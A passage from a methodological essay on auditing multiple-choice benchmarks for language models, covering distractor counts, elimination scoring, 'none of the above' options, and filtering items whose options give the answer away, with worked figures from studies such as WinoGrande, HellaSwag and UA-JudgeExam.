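When a model can rule out only some of the wrong options, the correction removes too little, and the error is largest with few options. An auditor who cut these items from ten options to two would wrongly conclude that the model's knowledge had risen from 64% to 80%. The auditor also can't tell from the scores whether the model rejected distractors because it knew they were wrong or because of a cue in their wording.

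Real models show this effect. *SEABED* (2026), a benchmark of audio reasoning for Southeast Asia, compares the same questions with ten options and with four. A model that either knows the answer or guesses at random can gain at most 15 points from having fewer options, which is the difference between the two chance levels. The strongest model gained 9.9 points, but weaker ones gained up to 18.5. On questions about ambiguity, GPT-Audio rose from 28.2% to 56.5%, or from 20% to 42% after correction for guessing. On dialect questions, MERaLiON rose from 13.0% to 28.2%, but only from 3% to 4% after correction, so its gain is about what guessing would produce. Partial elimination could explain GPT-Audio's gain, but so could the loss of strong distractors, because deleting six of nine distractors at random removes the most tempting one from two items in three.

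Results on medical questions are mixed. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models with one, two and three distractors per item. If a model either gets an item right regardless of the distractors or picks at random, the third distractor should lower accuracy half as much as the second, because chance falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and then to 1/4. On MedQA, Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost 14 points with the second distractor and 7 with the third, and the 72B version lost 7 and then 4, so both fit the prediction well. On difficult clinical cases from a medical journal, the 72B version lost 10 points and then 7.1, more than the predicted 5.

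The most detailed measurements come from a much simpler system. Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, studied Laya, a small network that assigns short texts to categories, using sets in which every longer list of options contained the shorter ones. Its accuracy a followed

log(a / (1 − a)) = α − c × log(k − 1)

where α and c are constants fitted to the data. A uniform guesser has c = 1, and Laya's values were between 0.68 and 0.88. A rule fitted on up to six options predicted accuracy with seven to twelve options to within 0.6 points on average. But it missed by 5 to 11 points on long lists that mixed five different sets of categories, and the texts were synthetic, so nobody should apply these values of c to an exam.

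When Khan and colleagues added options to a question, Laya's preference for the right option over a given wrong one changed. Removing an option from the old probabilities is therefore no substitute for running the shortened item. The strength of the most tempting wrong option also predicted errors better than the number of wrong options that beat the right one in one-to-one comparisons, so it matters a lot which option an auditor deletes.

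The number of options may matter little when a model can work out the answer before looking for it in the list. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) found no significant difference for GPT-4o between 5 and 11 options on 300 arithmetic word problems, though some other models did better with 5.

### How much elimination is worth

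In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a score comes from elimination. They pooled the options from five questions about the same passage into one list of 20 and asked the model to match each question to its answer. A model that recognizes the right answer should still find it in the longer list, but one that only picks the least bad of four options may not. On QuALITY, a test of reading long texts, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 24. They call this loss the elimination credit.

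The longer list did not lower scores by its length alone. When all the wrong options were replaced with right answers from unrelated groups, every text model scored at least as well as on the original items. But "elimination credit" is too narrow a name for the drop in scores, because a model with a rough sense of which answers are plausible will make more mistakes among 20 candidates than among four, even if it never eliminates anything. Some pooled questions also had more than one acceptable answer. A check by three models flagged 7.5% of the pooled QuALITY questions for this problem.

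Elimination can also be a method for answering questions. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, corrected a model's letter probabilities with PriDe, deleted every option with a below-average log-probability, and asked the question again. Averaged over six models, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 85.2% on a test with three options, from 69.6% to 75.9% on arithmetic with seven, and from 46.3% to 48.9% on MMLU-Pro with up to ten. Without the PriDe correction, the method lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score on the arithmetic questions from 74.2% to 65.1%, presumably because it deleted options whose letters the model was biased against. The gains required no new knowledge, so scores obtained with elimination aren't comparable with ordinary scores.

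Instead of trying to prevent elimination, a benchmark can score it. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) asks models to list the options they think are wrong. Under one rule, a model earns the share of distractors it eliminated, or nothing if it eliminated the key. Rejecting two of three distractors earns 2/3. A model that blindly eliminates m of k options scores

(k − m)/k × m/(k − 1)

on average. With four options, that is 25% for eliminating one, 33% for two and 25% for three, so the chance level depends on how many options a model chooses to reject. Another rule avoids this by giving 1/(k − 1) points for each distractor eliminated and −1 for the key, which makes the expected value of blind elimination zero.

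Both rules changed the ranking of 31 models more than rewording the standard prompt did. Part of this change arises because some models, such as Llama 3.1, eliminate options less readily than others. Elimination scoring is a reasonable way to reward partial knowledge, but it gives the same credit for rejecting a distractor because of its silly wording. Hiding the question would show how many distractors a model can reject from the options alone.

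### What exams for people suggest

Exam researchers have long studied how many options a question needs. They usually call a distractor non-functioning if fewer than 5% of candidates choose it. According to *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations*, a meta-analysis by Rodriguez concluded that three options, the correct answer and two distractors, are best in most settings.

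Good distractors are hard to write. In *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams*, only 7.1% of five-option medical school items had four functioning distractors, and 73.8% had two or fewer, including 14.2% with none. *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* found that only 13.8% of items in tests written by teaching staff had three functioning distractors.

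Using fewer options per item doesn't seem to make exams less reliable. *Fixed or mixed* compared tests on fetal monitoring and found a reliability of 0.78 with three options and 0.79 with four. The items separated strong from weak candidates equally well, and the average score was higher with three options (70.8%) than with four (63.8%). *Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions* compared five-option and three-option exams. All the distractors functioned in 6% of five-option items and 36% of three-option items. But deletion didn't reduce the share of items with no functioning distractor, which was 18% with five options and 24% with three, a difference that could be due to chance.

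Question writers struggle to produce enough good distractors, and this affects a benchmark whether people or models take it. The recommendation to use three options applies less well to models, because it rests partly on saving candidates' time so that a test can include more questions. Reading two more options takes a model very little extra computation, and the added options make lucky guesses less likely. Models may also choose distractors that no student picks, or ignore ones that students do pick.

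The 5% rule does not work well with strong models. If a model panel answers an item correctly 97% of the time, the three distractors share the remaining 3%, so the rule would delete all of them. An auditor would need to include weaker models or look at how the wrong answers are distributed among the distractors.

Distractors also seem to carry useful information about models. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model of ability to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 items. Each item gave 101% more information about a model's ability when the analysis included which wrong options the model favored, rather than only whether it was right. The analysis used the probabilities each model assigned to all the options before any reasoning. Someone who reports only accuracy already discards most of that information, so they would lose less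 by deleting a distractor. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that two distractors are enough for models because they are enough for students.

### Adding "none of the above"

In ordinary multiple choice, a model can succeed by picking the least bad option. If "none of the above" is on the list, the least bad of the other options may still be wrong.

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) made seven existing benchmarks harder, including MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA, by deleting one option at random from each item and adding "None of the above" at the end. The right answer stayed the same unless it was the deleted option, in which case "None of the above" became correct.

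Deleting the correct option doesn't work when a question asks for the best of several acceptable answers, because the next best answer then becomes correct. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find such questions and left them unchanged. These questions made up about 20% of MMLU and 5% or less of ARC, TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA.

Across 18 open models, accuracy fell by 12.1 points on average. Qwen2.5-7B lost the most, 19.7 points, while a version of it trained on the output of a reasoning model lost 7.3. Rankings also changed, and Qwen2.5-7B went from 2 points behind Llama 3.1 70B to 12 points behind. Step-by-step reasoning hardly changed the average drop on the MMLU family and GPQA, though several instruction-tuned models lost less than 2 points with it.

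Elhady and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra reasoning that a missing answer requires. But the drop combines at least two effects. The model gets less credit for picking the least bad option, and it also has the new task of deciding whether the best option is good enough and being willing to answer "none" if it isn't. A model that could reject every distractor but was reluctant to pick "none" would also lose points.

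That tendency to avoid "none" could be large enough to explain the whole drop. On MMLU, about 80% of the items changed, and "none" was the correct answer to a quarter of those, or 20% of the benchmark. The average score on the original items was 71.9%. A model that never picked "none" and otherwise answered as before would lose 0.20 × 71.9, or about 14 points. The actual average loss was 11.7 points.

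To separate the effects, an auditor can report one score for items where "none" is right and another for items where it is wrong. Kodavali and Singh (2026) did this with small open models in *LANTERN*. When "None of these" replaced a distractor, accuracy rose slightly for most models on three of the four benchmarks. When it replaced the key, accuracy fell sharply. The exception was MuSR, a set of reasoning problems on which the models picked "none" too readily. Kodavali and Singh noticed this preference in items with only two or three options. So models can be biased toward or against "none", and the direction may depend on how many options remain.

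"None" also has to be correct in the right share of items, or it becomes a cue itself. If it appears in a set of k-option items and is the key in a share g of them, always picking it scores g, while guessing among the other options scores (1 − g)/(k − 1). These scores are equal only when g = 1/k, which is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. WiCkeD achieves this on average among the items it changes by choosing which option to delete uniformly at random.

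This balance doesn't remove cues in the other options. If the keys in a benchmark are usually longer than the distractors, a list with no long option suggests that the key was deleted and "none" is correct.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced the key in every item with "none of the other answers", so g was 100% and a model that always picked that option would have scored perfectly. On MMLU in English, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%. The researchers interpret the drops as evidence that models rely on memorized answers. But a model that simply could not use a memorized answer would score about 25% by guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo could score 9% only by avoiding "none", which the researchers acknowledge when they suggest that models have learned that this option is rarely correct.

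In the same study, accuracy fell by an average of 57% of its original value on MMLU and by 50% on a university entrance exam that had never been public. Memorized MMLU items may explain the difference, but contamination is unlikely to explain most of the loss, since accuracy fell nearly as much on the unpublished exam.

### When no option is right

If an auditor accidentally deletes the correct option, models may pick a wrong one without pointing out the problem. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple addition problems with two wrong answers and told them to reply only with A or B. A model got credit for objecting or for giving the correct sum. GPT-4o never did either, although it scored 100% when one of the two options was right. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku picked an option even when both were random nouns such as "chair" and "apple".

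This test measures obedience as well as judgment, because the instruction rules out the right response, which is to object that both options are wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected 99% of the time when the prompt warned that the answer might be missing and almost never without the warning, so it could evidently tell that both options were wrong. Letting models reason step by step also helped a lot. People make the same mistake. Fifty volunteers noticed the problem in an average of 2 out of 3 such questions, and 14 of them never noticed it.

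Letting models answer "none" solves only part of the problem. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the right answers to two of the five questions in each QuALITY group and told the models to write "none" if an answer was missing. Seven of the eight open-weight models still answered 87% to 100% of the unanswerable questions. The rates were lower when models could write "none" on ordinary four-option items, and lowest when "none of these" was a printed option, at 10% to 56% across all eleven models. But the printed option also made ten of the eleven reject more answerable questions than they had in the five-question groups.

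The wording of the replacement option also affects the results. On the clinical cases, Guo and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". GPT-5.2 chose these about 50%, 25% and 20% of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong diagnosis or treatment. Guo and colleagues call the gap between finding a right answer and rejecting wrong ones a "humility deficit". The term fits "I don't know" less well than it seems, because a model that has confidently ruled out every other option knows that none of them is right. "None of the Above" is the clearest of the three for testing whether a model can reject the distractors.

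## Deleting the questions whose options give the answer away

Item filtering removes an item when models can answer it from the options alone. It doesn't require writing new text or knowing which cue is responsible, so it is an obvious repair for a benchmark that fails a choices-only test. Filtering works well against the models used to do it, but other models can still answer some of the remaining items from the options alone.

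The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose one or more filtering models, and set aside several held-out models. At least one held-out model should be stronger than the filtering models.
2. Show each filtering model the options of every item, without the stem, in several random orders, and count how often it picks the key.
3. Remove every item on which the number of hits reaches a threshold.
4. Give the remaining items to the held-out models, again without the stem.

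An auditor who skips the last step learns only that the filtering model does badly on items chosen because it did badly on them.

### How many hits should remove an item

The threshold should be high enough that luck alone rarely removes an item. OPD, the filter that Cao and colleagues built from their contamination detector, uses four random orders and removes an item after two or more hits. On a four-option item, a model that guesses afresh each time gets at least two hits with probability

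1 − (3/4)⁴ − 4 × (1/4) × (3/4)³ = 67/256 ≈ 26%

so OPD would remove about a quarter of a benchmark that has no leak at all.

The same rate appears in Cao and colleagues' own results. They required two hits out of four because that gave the best balance of precision and recall in their detection test, which mixed 5,000 contaminated HellaSwag items with 5,000 clean MMLU items. OPD flagged 84.7% of the HellaSwag items, and 76.4% of the items it flagged were from HellaSwag. These figures imply that it also flagged about 1,310 of the clean MMLU items, or 26%. Requiring all four hits would have lowered that to 5% and still caught 58.3% of the HellaSwag items.

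Half of the items in this test were contaminated, which favors a low threshold. If only one item in ten were contaminated, about three-quarters of the items flagged after two hits would be clean.

Using many filtering models makes false flags much more common. Cao and colleagues filtered with every model they wanted to test and removed an item if any one model flagged it. The table shows how many clean four-option items different rules would remove if the models guessed independently.

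| Rule | One model | Any of 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more hits in 4 (OPD) | 26.2% | 99.4% |
| 3 or more hits in 4 | 5.1% | 58.8% |
| 4 hits in 4 | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| 5 or more hits in 8 | 2.7% | 37.5% |
| 6 or more hits in 8 | 0.4% | 6.9% |

Real models share many of their preferences, so their flags overlap and the actual losses are smaller. Cao and colleagues don't say how many items survived, but for ARC the number can be inferred from the scores. All 17 models' scores are consistent with 1,165 items before pruning and 460 afterwards, so pruning apparently removed about 61% of the items. Cao and colleagues left CEVAL out of the results because it lost so many items.

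A higher threshold protects against lucky guesses, but not against a model that picks the same text in every order, because that model will get every try right on some clean items. An auditor can use the distractors to estimate how many clean items are wrongly deleted. If the model picks 10% of the distractors at least five times out of eight, it would probably have picked about 10% of the keys that often without any leak.

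### What lower scores on a pruned benchmark mean

After pruning, scores with the question visible fell in 84 of the 85 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was InternLM-2-7B, whose OpenbookQA score rose from 68.8% to 72.4%. The average drop on HellaSwag was 22.77 points. Cao and colleagues take the drops as a measure of how much the options had affected the original scores.

The drops could also occur if the models never used the options as a shortcut. Suppose a filter flags 400 of 1,000 items, and a model that reads the questions properly gets 90% of the flagged items and 70% of the others right. Deleting the flagged items lowers its score from 78% to 70% only because they were easier. This is quite likely in practice, since a model that knows a topic well will do better on it whether or not it sees the question.

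Some of the removed items surely deserved removal. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that grammatical errors in HellaSwag's distractors may make items easier by making those options less probable. But we can't use the size of the drop to tell such items from sound, easy ones.

The filtering also used every model in the pool, so none was held out to test the result. Each model answered every surviving item correctly at most once in four tries, so a choices-only score from the same runs could not exceed the 25% expected from guessing, whatever the items were like. A model that guessed at random would average only 14% on the items that survived its own filtering, and 25% on the same items in a new run. Cao and colleagues report no choices-only scores for the pruned benchmarks, so we don't know whether the pruning removed the leak for any other model.

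### Clean for one model, open to another

Ovcharov used a stricter rule on UA-JudgeExam and did test held-out models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had tried to answer each item eight times from the options alone, and the rule removed every item that Haiku answered correctly at least five times. If Haiku had guessed at random, the rule would have removed about 330 items, or 2.7% of the bank. It removed 3,853. Nine more were removed because too few of Haiku's replies contained a letter, which left 8,128 items, or 67.8% of the bank.

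Ovcharov then gave Haiku and 18 held-out models the options of these items in their printed order. The last column of the table shows each model's score minus the score it would get from its slot preference alone.

| Model | Choices-only accuracy, kept items | Points above slot preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | +8.1 |
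| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | +3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o | 25.3% to 26.7% | +1.2 to +1.6 |
| Nine other held-out models | 22.5% to 29.2% | −1.4 to +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (filtering model) | 20.4% | −4.3 |

The question bank looks free of giveaway options when tested with Haiku, but GPT-5.6 still picks the correct answer for more than half of the items without seeing the questions. Gemini does almost as well, so the problem isn't limited to one company's models.

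The filter removed items that other models could often answer from the options alone. On a sample of 200 removed items, 11 of the 12 held-out models scored between 52% and 79% without the question. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which nearly always answers A. Weighting each model's scores on the removed and kept items by their original proportions gives an estimate for the whole bank. Amazon's Nova Pro would score about 36% on it and scored 23.2% after filtering, so its advantage over chance disappeared. GPT-5.6 would score about 60%, and filtering removed only a quarter of its advantage.

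GPT-5.6 might have memorized the answers, which have been public since July 2024. Ovcharov tested three other models for memorization by hiding one distractor and asking for its exact wording, which can't be derived from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word on 8.6% of 406 items and GPT-5.4 on 6.4%, so both were probably trained on some of the bank. Without the question, they were no better at picking the key in those items than in the others. But this comparison uses few items, and for Gemini the true difference could be anywhere from −20 to +14 points. GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly end before the bank's publication, gained almost no advantage from the options, but it's also a weaker model.

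A difference in legal knowledge seems the more likely explanation. With the question visible, GPT-5.6 correctly answered 95.8% of a sample of the kept items and Haiku 57.5%. A model with a good knowledge of the civil code can reject an option that misstates it, while a weaker model can't rule out the same option and so can't flag the item. If this is right, a filter finds only the leaks that its model has enough knowledge to use.

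### Why the filtering model scores below chance

Haiku's 20.4% is a side effect of the selection, not a sign of an especially clean benchmark. As a simpler example, suppose the key is the longest option in 350 of 1,000 four-option items, where chance would give 250. If the auditor removes all 350, the longest option is never right in the remaining 650, so a model can rule it out and get 33% by guessing among the other three. To make length useless as a cue, the auditor should remove only 133 of the 350, because the key is then the longest option in 217 of 867 items, or 25%.

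The filter did the same to Haiku's preferences, removing the items on which Haiku usually picked the key and keeping those on which it usually picked a distractor. Haiku had missed the key in all eight tries on about 43% of the kept items, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. When rerun on the kept items, Haiku repeated many of its wrong choices. Bad luck in the first runs can't explain this, since a model that guesses afresh would have returned to 25% accuracy.

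Models that tend to pick the same options as Haiku also pick some of the same wrong answers. In the first round, ten of the twelve held-out models picked the same option as Haiku on 42% to 53% of items, compared with the 25% expected if they chose independently. Ovcharov also found that models that agreed more with Haiku had larger gaps between their scores on removed and kept items, with a correlation of 0.89. But most of that correlation comes from Llama 3.1 8B. Without it, the correlation over the other eleven models is 0.58, which could well be chance. The correlation is also partly arithmetic, because Haiku is usually wrong on the kept items, so a model that agrees with it there is usually wrong too.

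The shared preferences make a held-out model's score near 25% hard to interpret. Nova Pro may be unable to use any of the remaining cues, or it may use some successfully but lose as many points on items where it shares Haiku's wrong choice. A chance-level score on filtered items is therefore weaker evidence of a clean benchmark than the same score on unfiltered items.

An auditor could raise Haiku's score to 25% by restoring some of the removed items. Haiku scored 80% on the sample of removed items, so restoring about 680, chosen at random from all those removed, would be enough. This would undo the penalty for Haiku's preferences, but it would also restore leaking items and raise GPT-5.6's score to about 54%.

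### Filtering with a stronger model

If a weak model misses many of the leaks, the natural response is to filter with the strongest model available. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried this years earlier in *WinoGrande*, where they developed AFLite ("lightweight adversarial filtering") for a test of common sense.

A WinoGrande item is a sentence with a blank and two options for filling it. In one, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, and the model has to decide which of them had less time to get ready for school. Crowd workers wrote the items in pairs called twins, in which a small change, such as replacing "less" with "more", reverses the answer.

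AFLite uses a language model to turn each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For WinoGrande, the researchers used RoBERTa, a strong model at the time. They first trained it on 6,000 items, which they then discarded. The algorithm repeats the following steps on the remaining 47,000 or so.

- Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a random 10,000 items, and let each one predict the answers to the items it wasn't trained on.
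- Give each item a score, equal to the share of these predictions that were right.
- Remove the 500 items with the highest scores, as long as the scores are at least 0.75.

The filtering stops when fewer than 500 items reach the score for removal. For WinoGrande, this left 12,282 items. A typical removed item says that a monkey liked balls and ignored blocks because it found "them" exciting. A classifier can solve this by matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey liked.

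AFLite uses the complete item, unlike the filters of Ovcharov and of Cao and colleagues, so it can find cues that depend on the stem. But it may also remove items that a model answers by understanding the sentence.

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) compared weaker and stronger filtering models on SNLI, where guessing among the three labels gives about 33% accuracy. They retrained each model on the filtered data before testing it. The weakest filter used ESIM, an older kind of network.

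| Filter built with | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 91.3% | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| ESIM | 74.7% | 78.9% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 61.8% | 71.4% | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

Replacing ESIM with RoBERTa, a stronger filter, lowered RoBERTa's score by 16.3 points on complete examples but only 5.1 points on the hypothesis alone, so most of the added difficulty came from something other than removing cues in the hypothesis. The hypothesis-only score also stayed well above one third, although this may partly reflect a less even mix of labels after filtering. Human scores fell by 4.5 points, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove examples that are genuinely easy.

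Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran AFLite with 18 different filtering models on four datasets, this time filtering only the test data. Stronger filtering models again produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models changed with the choice of filtering model. On MNLI, another inference dataset, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none exceeded 45% after the strongest filter. With scores in a narrow range just above chance, a few lucky answers could change a model's rank. Models also did especially badly on tests filtered with the same base model.

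These results are for filters that see the whole item, but the penalty for the filter's own model has the same cause as Haiku's 20.4%. Filtering with the strongest model would probably turn its advantage, the largest of any model, into a handicap, which would benefit its developer's competitors.

Filtering the remaining 8,128 items with GPT-5.6 under the same rule would also remove many of them. If GPT-5.6 can find the answers to 35% of these items from the options and guesses the rest, which would explain its 51.5% accuracy, about 5,100 items would remain. If it picks the same option however the options are ordered, the filter would remove every item it gets right and leave about 3,900, a third of the original bank. A stronger model released later might still find the answers to some of those from the options.

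Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting the loss. This should catch more leaks than filtering with one model, and the handicap would not fall entirely on one company's model. However, if one flag is enough to remove an item, each added model also removes more clean items. Requiring flags from two or three models would keep most of these, but it would also keep items that leak only to the strongest model, which in UA-JudgeExam are the ones Haiku's filter missed. Filtering with several models is therefore worthwhile only with a high threshold and a strong held-out model, and the results will still apply only to models like the ones tested.

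### What later models did to WinoGrande

When WinoGrande came out, RoBERTa scored 79.1% on it, compared with 94.0% for people. But RoBERTa's score depended on which items it trained on. After training only on the 9,248 filtered training items, it scored at chance. After training on 10,234 items drawn from the larger set, which included items that AFLite had removed, it scored 74.7%. RoBERTa thus learned something from the removed items that helped it on the filtered test. This could be common sense or a cue that survived the filter, and the scores don't distinguish between them.

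By 2021 a system called UNICORN, trained on WinoGrande and other commonsense tests, had reached 91.3% on WinoGrande (*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, 2022). Models without such training took longer to score as high. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 80.2% for Llama 2 70B and 87.5% for GPT-4. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (*Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, 2025) measured 94.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the original English test, slightly above the human score, with three worked examples in the prompt.

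*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* argues that many of the filtered items still have shortcuts. In one, a doctor diagnoses one man with bipolar disorder and another with anxiety, and the question is which of them had terrible nerves. A model can answer by word association, because "anxiety" and "nerves" often appear together. This example is good evidence that AFLite missed some cues. The rise in scores isn't, because a model with ordinary common sense would also get these items right. The scores do show that filtering against a 2019 model didn't keep the items difficult for later models.

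### Topics, difficulty and faulty items

Filtering changes which abilities a benchmark measures, because some topics have more leaks than others. Haiku's filter kept 74.3% of the administrative law items in UA-JudgeExam, 70.6% of the commercial, 64.6% of the civil, 63.2% of the criminal and 61.4% of the general items. Administrative law's share of the filtered bank is therefore about a tenth larger than its share of the original.

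The shift is probably larger on a benchmark as varied as MMLU. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-72B scored above 50% without seeing the question in more than half of the subjects, but its accuracy stayed near chance in algebra and logic. A pruned MMLU will therefore give more weight to algebra and logic. The auditor can correct for this by averaging the per-topic accuracies using the topics' original weights, if enough items remain in each topic.

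The remaining items also tend to be harder, even with the question visible. Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 74.0% of the kept items in Ovcharov's sample and 90.5% of the removed ones. The figures for Google's Gemma 3 12B were 47.2% and 74.5%, while GPT-5.6 scored about 96% on both. Filtering lowers Gemma's score by about 9 points compared with the whole bank, Sonnet's by 5 and GPT-5.6's hardly at all, so the gap between the models widens. Part of that widening may come from removing shortcuts that had helped the weaker models, and part must come from losing easy items, but these scores don't show how large each part is.

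Some of the hard items that survive are faulty. If an item's marked key is wrong, a good model will pick the true answer, and the filter will count a miss and keep the item. Phang and colleagues found that AFLite kept a disproportionate share of examples on which human annotators disagreed. While translating WinoGrande's 1,767 test items, Ojastu and colleagues found 89 that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked. Four open models averaged 56.5% on those items in English, little better than guessing between the two options. It isn't clear how much AFLite contributed to this, since crowd workers wrote the items and the removed ones may be just as faulty. Someone should still read a sample of the kept items, starting with those where strong models that can see the question agree on a distractor.

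Filtering can remove a protection against shortcuts. A complete pair of WinoGrande twins works like a contrast set, because a model that ignores the changed word scores exactly 50% on the pair. AFLite often deleted only one twin. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the kept items had no twin, but a recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* found 56%. A filter should keep or remove both twins together.

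### Deleting the cue instead of the item

Most of these side effects arise because filtering changes which items remain. An auditor who knows the cue can instead delete it from every item. Ovcharov cites a study by Watson and colleagues (2026) of 33,158 claims before British employment tribunals. The task was to predict the outcome, but some of the text gave it away. When Watson and colleagues removed that language, the predictions became only negligibly worse, so the rest of the text contained evidence about the outcome.

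In a multiple-choice benchmark, the equivalent would be to cut the hedging words from every correct option. The topics stay the same, and the result doesn't depend on which items a particular model got right. The auditor can check the edit by testing whether hedging words still predict the correct option.

Ovcharov's conclusion that only deleting the cue leaves the measurement intact is too strong as a general rule. Other cues may remain unnoticed, and a stronger model may use them, as GPT-5.6 used cues that Haiku missed. Item filtering can act even on cues that nobody can name. Deletion is still the better choice for flaws such as extra length, hedging or a grammatical mismatch, which an editor can remove without changing what the option means. But if the cue is the meaning itself, as when a distractor in UA-JudgeExam is recognizably wrong because it misstates the civil code, the only way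 to remove the cue is to write a different distractor.

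## Replacing distractors and adding more

If an option gives the answer away by its meaning, trimming its wording won't help, and deleting it may leave too few good distractors, so the remaining repair is to write new ones. Most projects that have done this wanted harder questions because models were scoring too high, and they judged the result by how far scores fell. But a lower score is poor evidence that a shortcut is gone, because scores also fall when there are more options to confuse with the key or when a new distractor is correct.

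### Distractors chosen because a model falls for them

In 2018 Rowan Zellers and colleagues released SWAG, a test of common sense. Each item gives a scene from a video caption and four possible continuations. The real continuation comes from the caption, and a language model wrote the other three. Zellers and colleagues used a procedure called adversarial filtering to make those three hard to spot.

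1. Let the language model write far more wrong endings than the items need.
2. Train classifiers on part of the data to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the rest of the data, replace the endings that the classifiers spot easily with ones that fool them.
4. Split the data again and repeat until the classifiers do little better than guess.

People scored 88% on the resulting dataset, while the best model of the time scored less than 60%. Within months BERT, a much stronger model from Google, reached 86%. Part of BERT's score came from picking up differences between human and machine writing that the older classifiers had missed, rather than from common sense. When Zellers and colleagues trained BERT on the endings alone, it still scored 74.8%, compared with 86.7% when it also saw the scene.

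HellaSwag, their 2019 successor, used the same procedure with stronger models. An early GPT model wrote the endings and BERT filtered them. BERT's score fell below 48%, while people scored above 95%. The drop is weak evidence about the options, though, because BERT was now the filtering model. Its low score has the same cause as Claude Haiku's 20.4% on the UA-JudgeExam items that Haiku had filtered.

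Later models could often answer HellaSwag from the endings alone, much as BERT had with SWAG. InternLM-2.5-7B, for example, picks the right ending 74.9% of the time without seeing the scene. Some of this accuracy may come from having memorized the items. But people wrote the right endings and a 2018 language model wrote the wrong ones, and a newer model is probably better at recognizing human writing than either the 2018 model or the one that filtered its endings.

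*QASC* (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2020) had people write the misleading options instead. Crowd workers wrote science questions, and each question had to include a wrong option that a search program or BERT preferred to the right answer. Workers earned a bonus if they misled both systems. Five other workers then tried each question, and 7,660 questions remained after this check. The search program scored 32% on them and BERT scored 39%. Khot and colleagues then expanded each question to eight options, choosing extra distractors that misled several models. This method avoided SWAG's many rounds of filtering, but it still selected distractors by their effect on the models available at the time.

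Selecting distractors this way also favors mistakes in the benchmark, because good models will reliably choose an option that is correct but marked wrong. *BenchMarker* flags 18% of HellaSwag items as having more than one correct answer.

### From four options to ten

MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from MMLU's four to as many as ten, using a language model to write the extra distractors. It also added questions that need more reasoning. MMMU-Pro started with MMMU, a set of college-level questions about pictures, removed the questions that a text-only model could answer, and then added options. It reported scores 16.8 to 26.9 points below those on MMMU.

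*BenchMarker* reports that ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. If every MMLU-Pro item is treated as having ten options, correcting for chance changes these averages to 72% and 59%. The drop is still large, but MMLU-Pro changed the questions as well as the options, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from the new distractors.

The lower scores on MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro don't mean that their options leak less. Classifiers that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options alone scored 39% on MMLU, 41% on MMLU-Pro and 51% on MMMU-Pro. Eltahir and colleagues tested nine vision models on MMMU-Pro, and the best also scored about 51% when given both the question and the picture. With the question but not the picture, the nine models scored 22% to 33%, where chance is 10%.

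A possible reason is that the new distractors and the key have different authors. If a classifier learns to recognize the six distractors that a language model added to an MMLU question, it can rule them out and choose among the original four options. Random guessing is then right 25% of the time instead of 10%, and any cues in the original options still work. A classifier that did this perfectly would score about the same on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU despite the extra options, which is roughly what happened. This doesn't prove the explanation, because MMLU-Pro also has questions from other sources and the scores don't show which options the classifier rejected.

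### Repairs that add new flaws

*BenchMarker* examines up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. Its language-model judges look for shortcuts and for online copies of the items, and check every item against 19 rules that educators use for writing questions, such as having one correct answer and plausible distractors. On seven of the benchmarks, more than 90% of the items seem to break at least two rules. Items in benchmarks taken from student exams break fewer rules.

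The researchers then ran the same checks on three revised benchmarks. Two of them are GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, and MMLU-Redux, which corrects ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys in MMLU.

| Benchmark | Mean accuracy of ten models | Items with a shortcut | Writing rules broken per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78% | 31% | 42% |
| GoldenSwag | 84% | 34% | 44% |
| MMLU | 79% | 12% | 12% |
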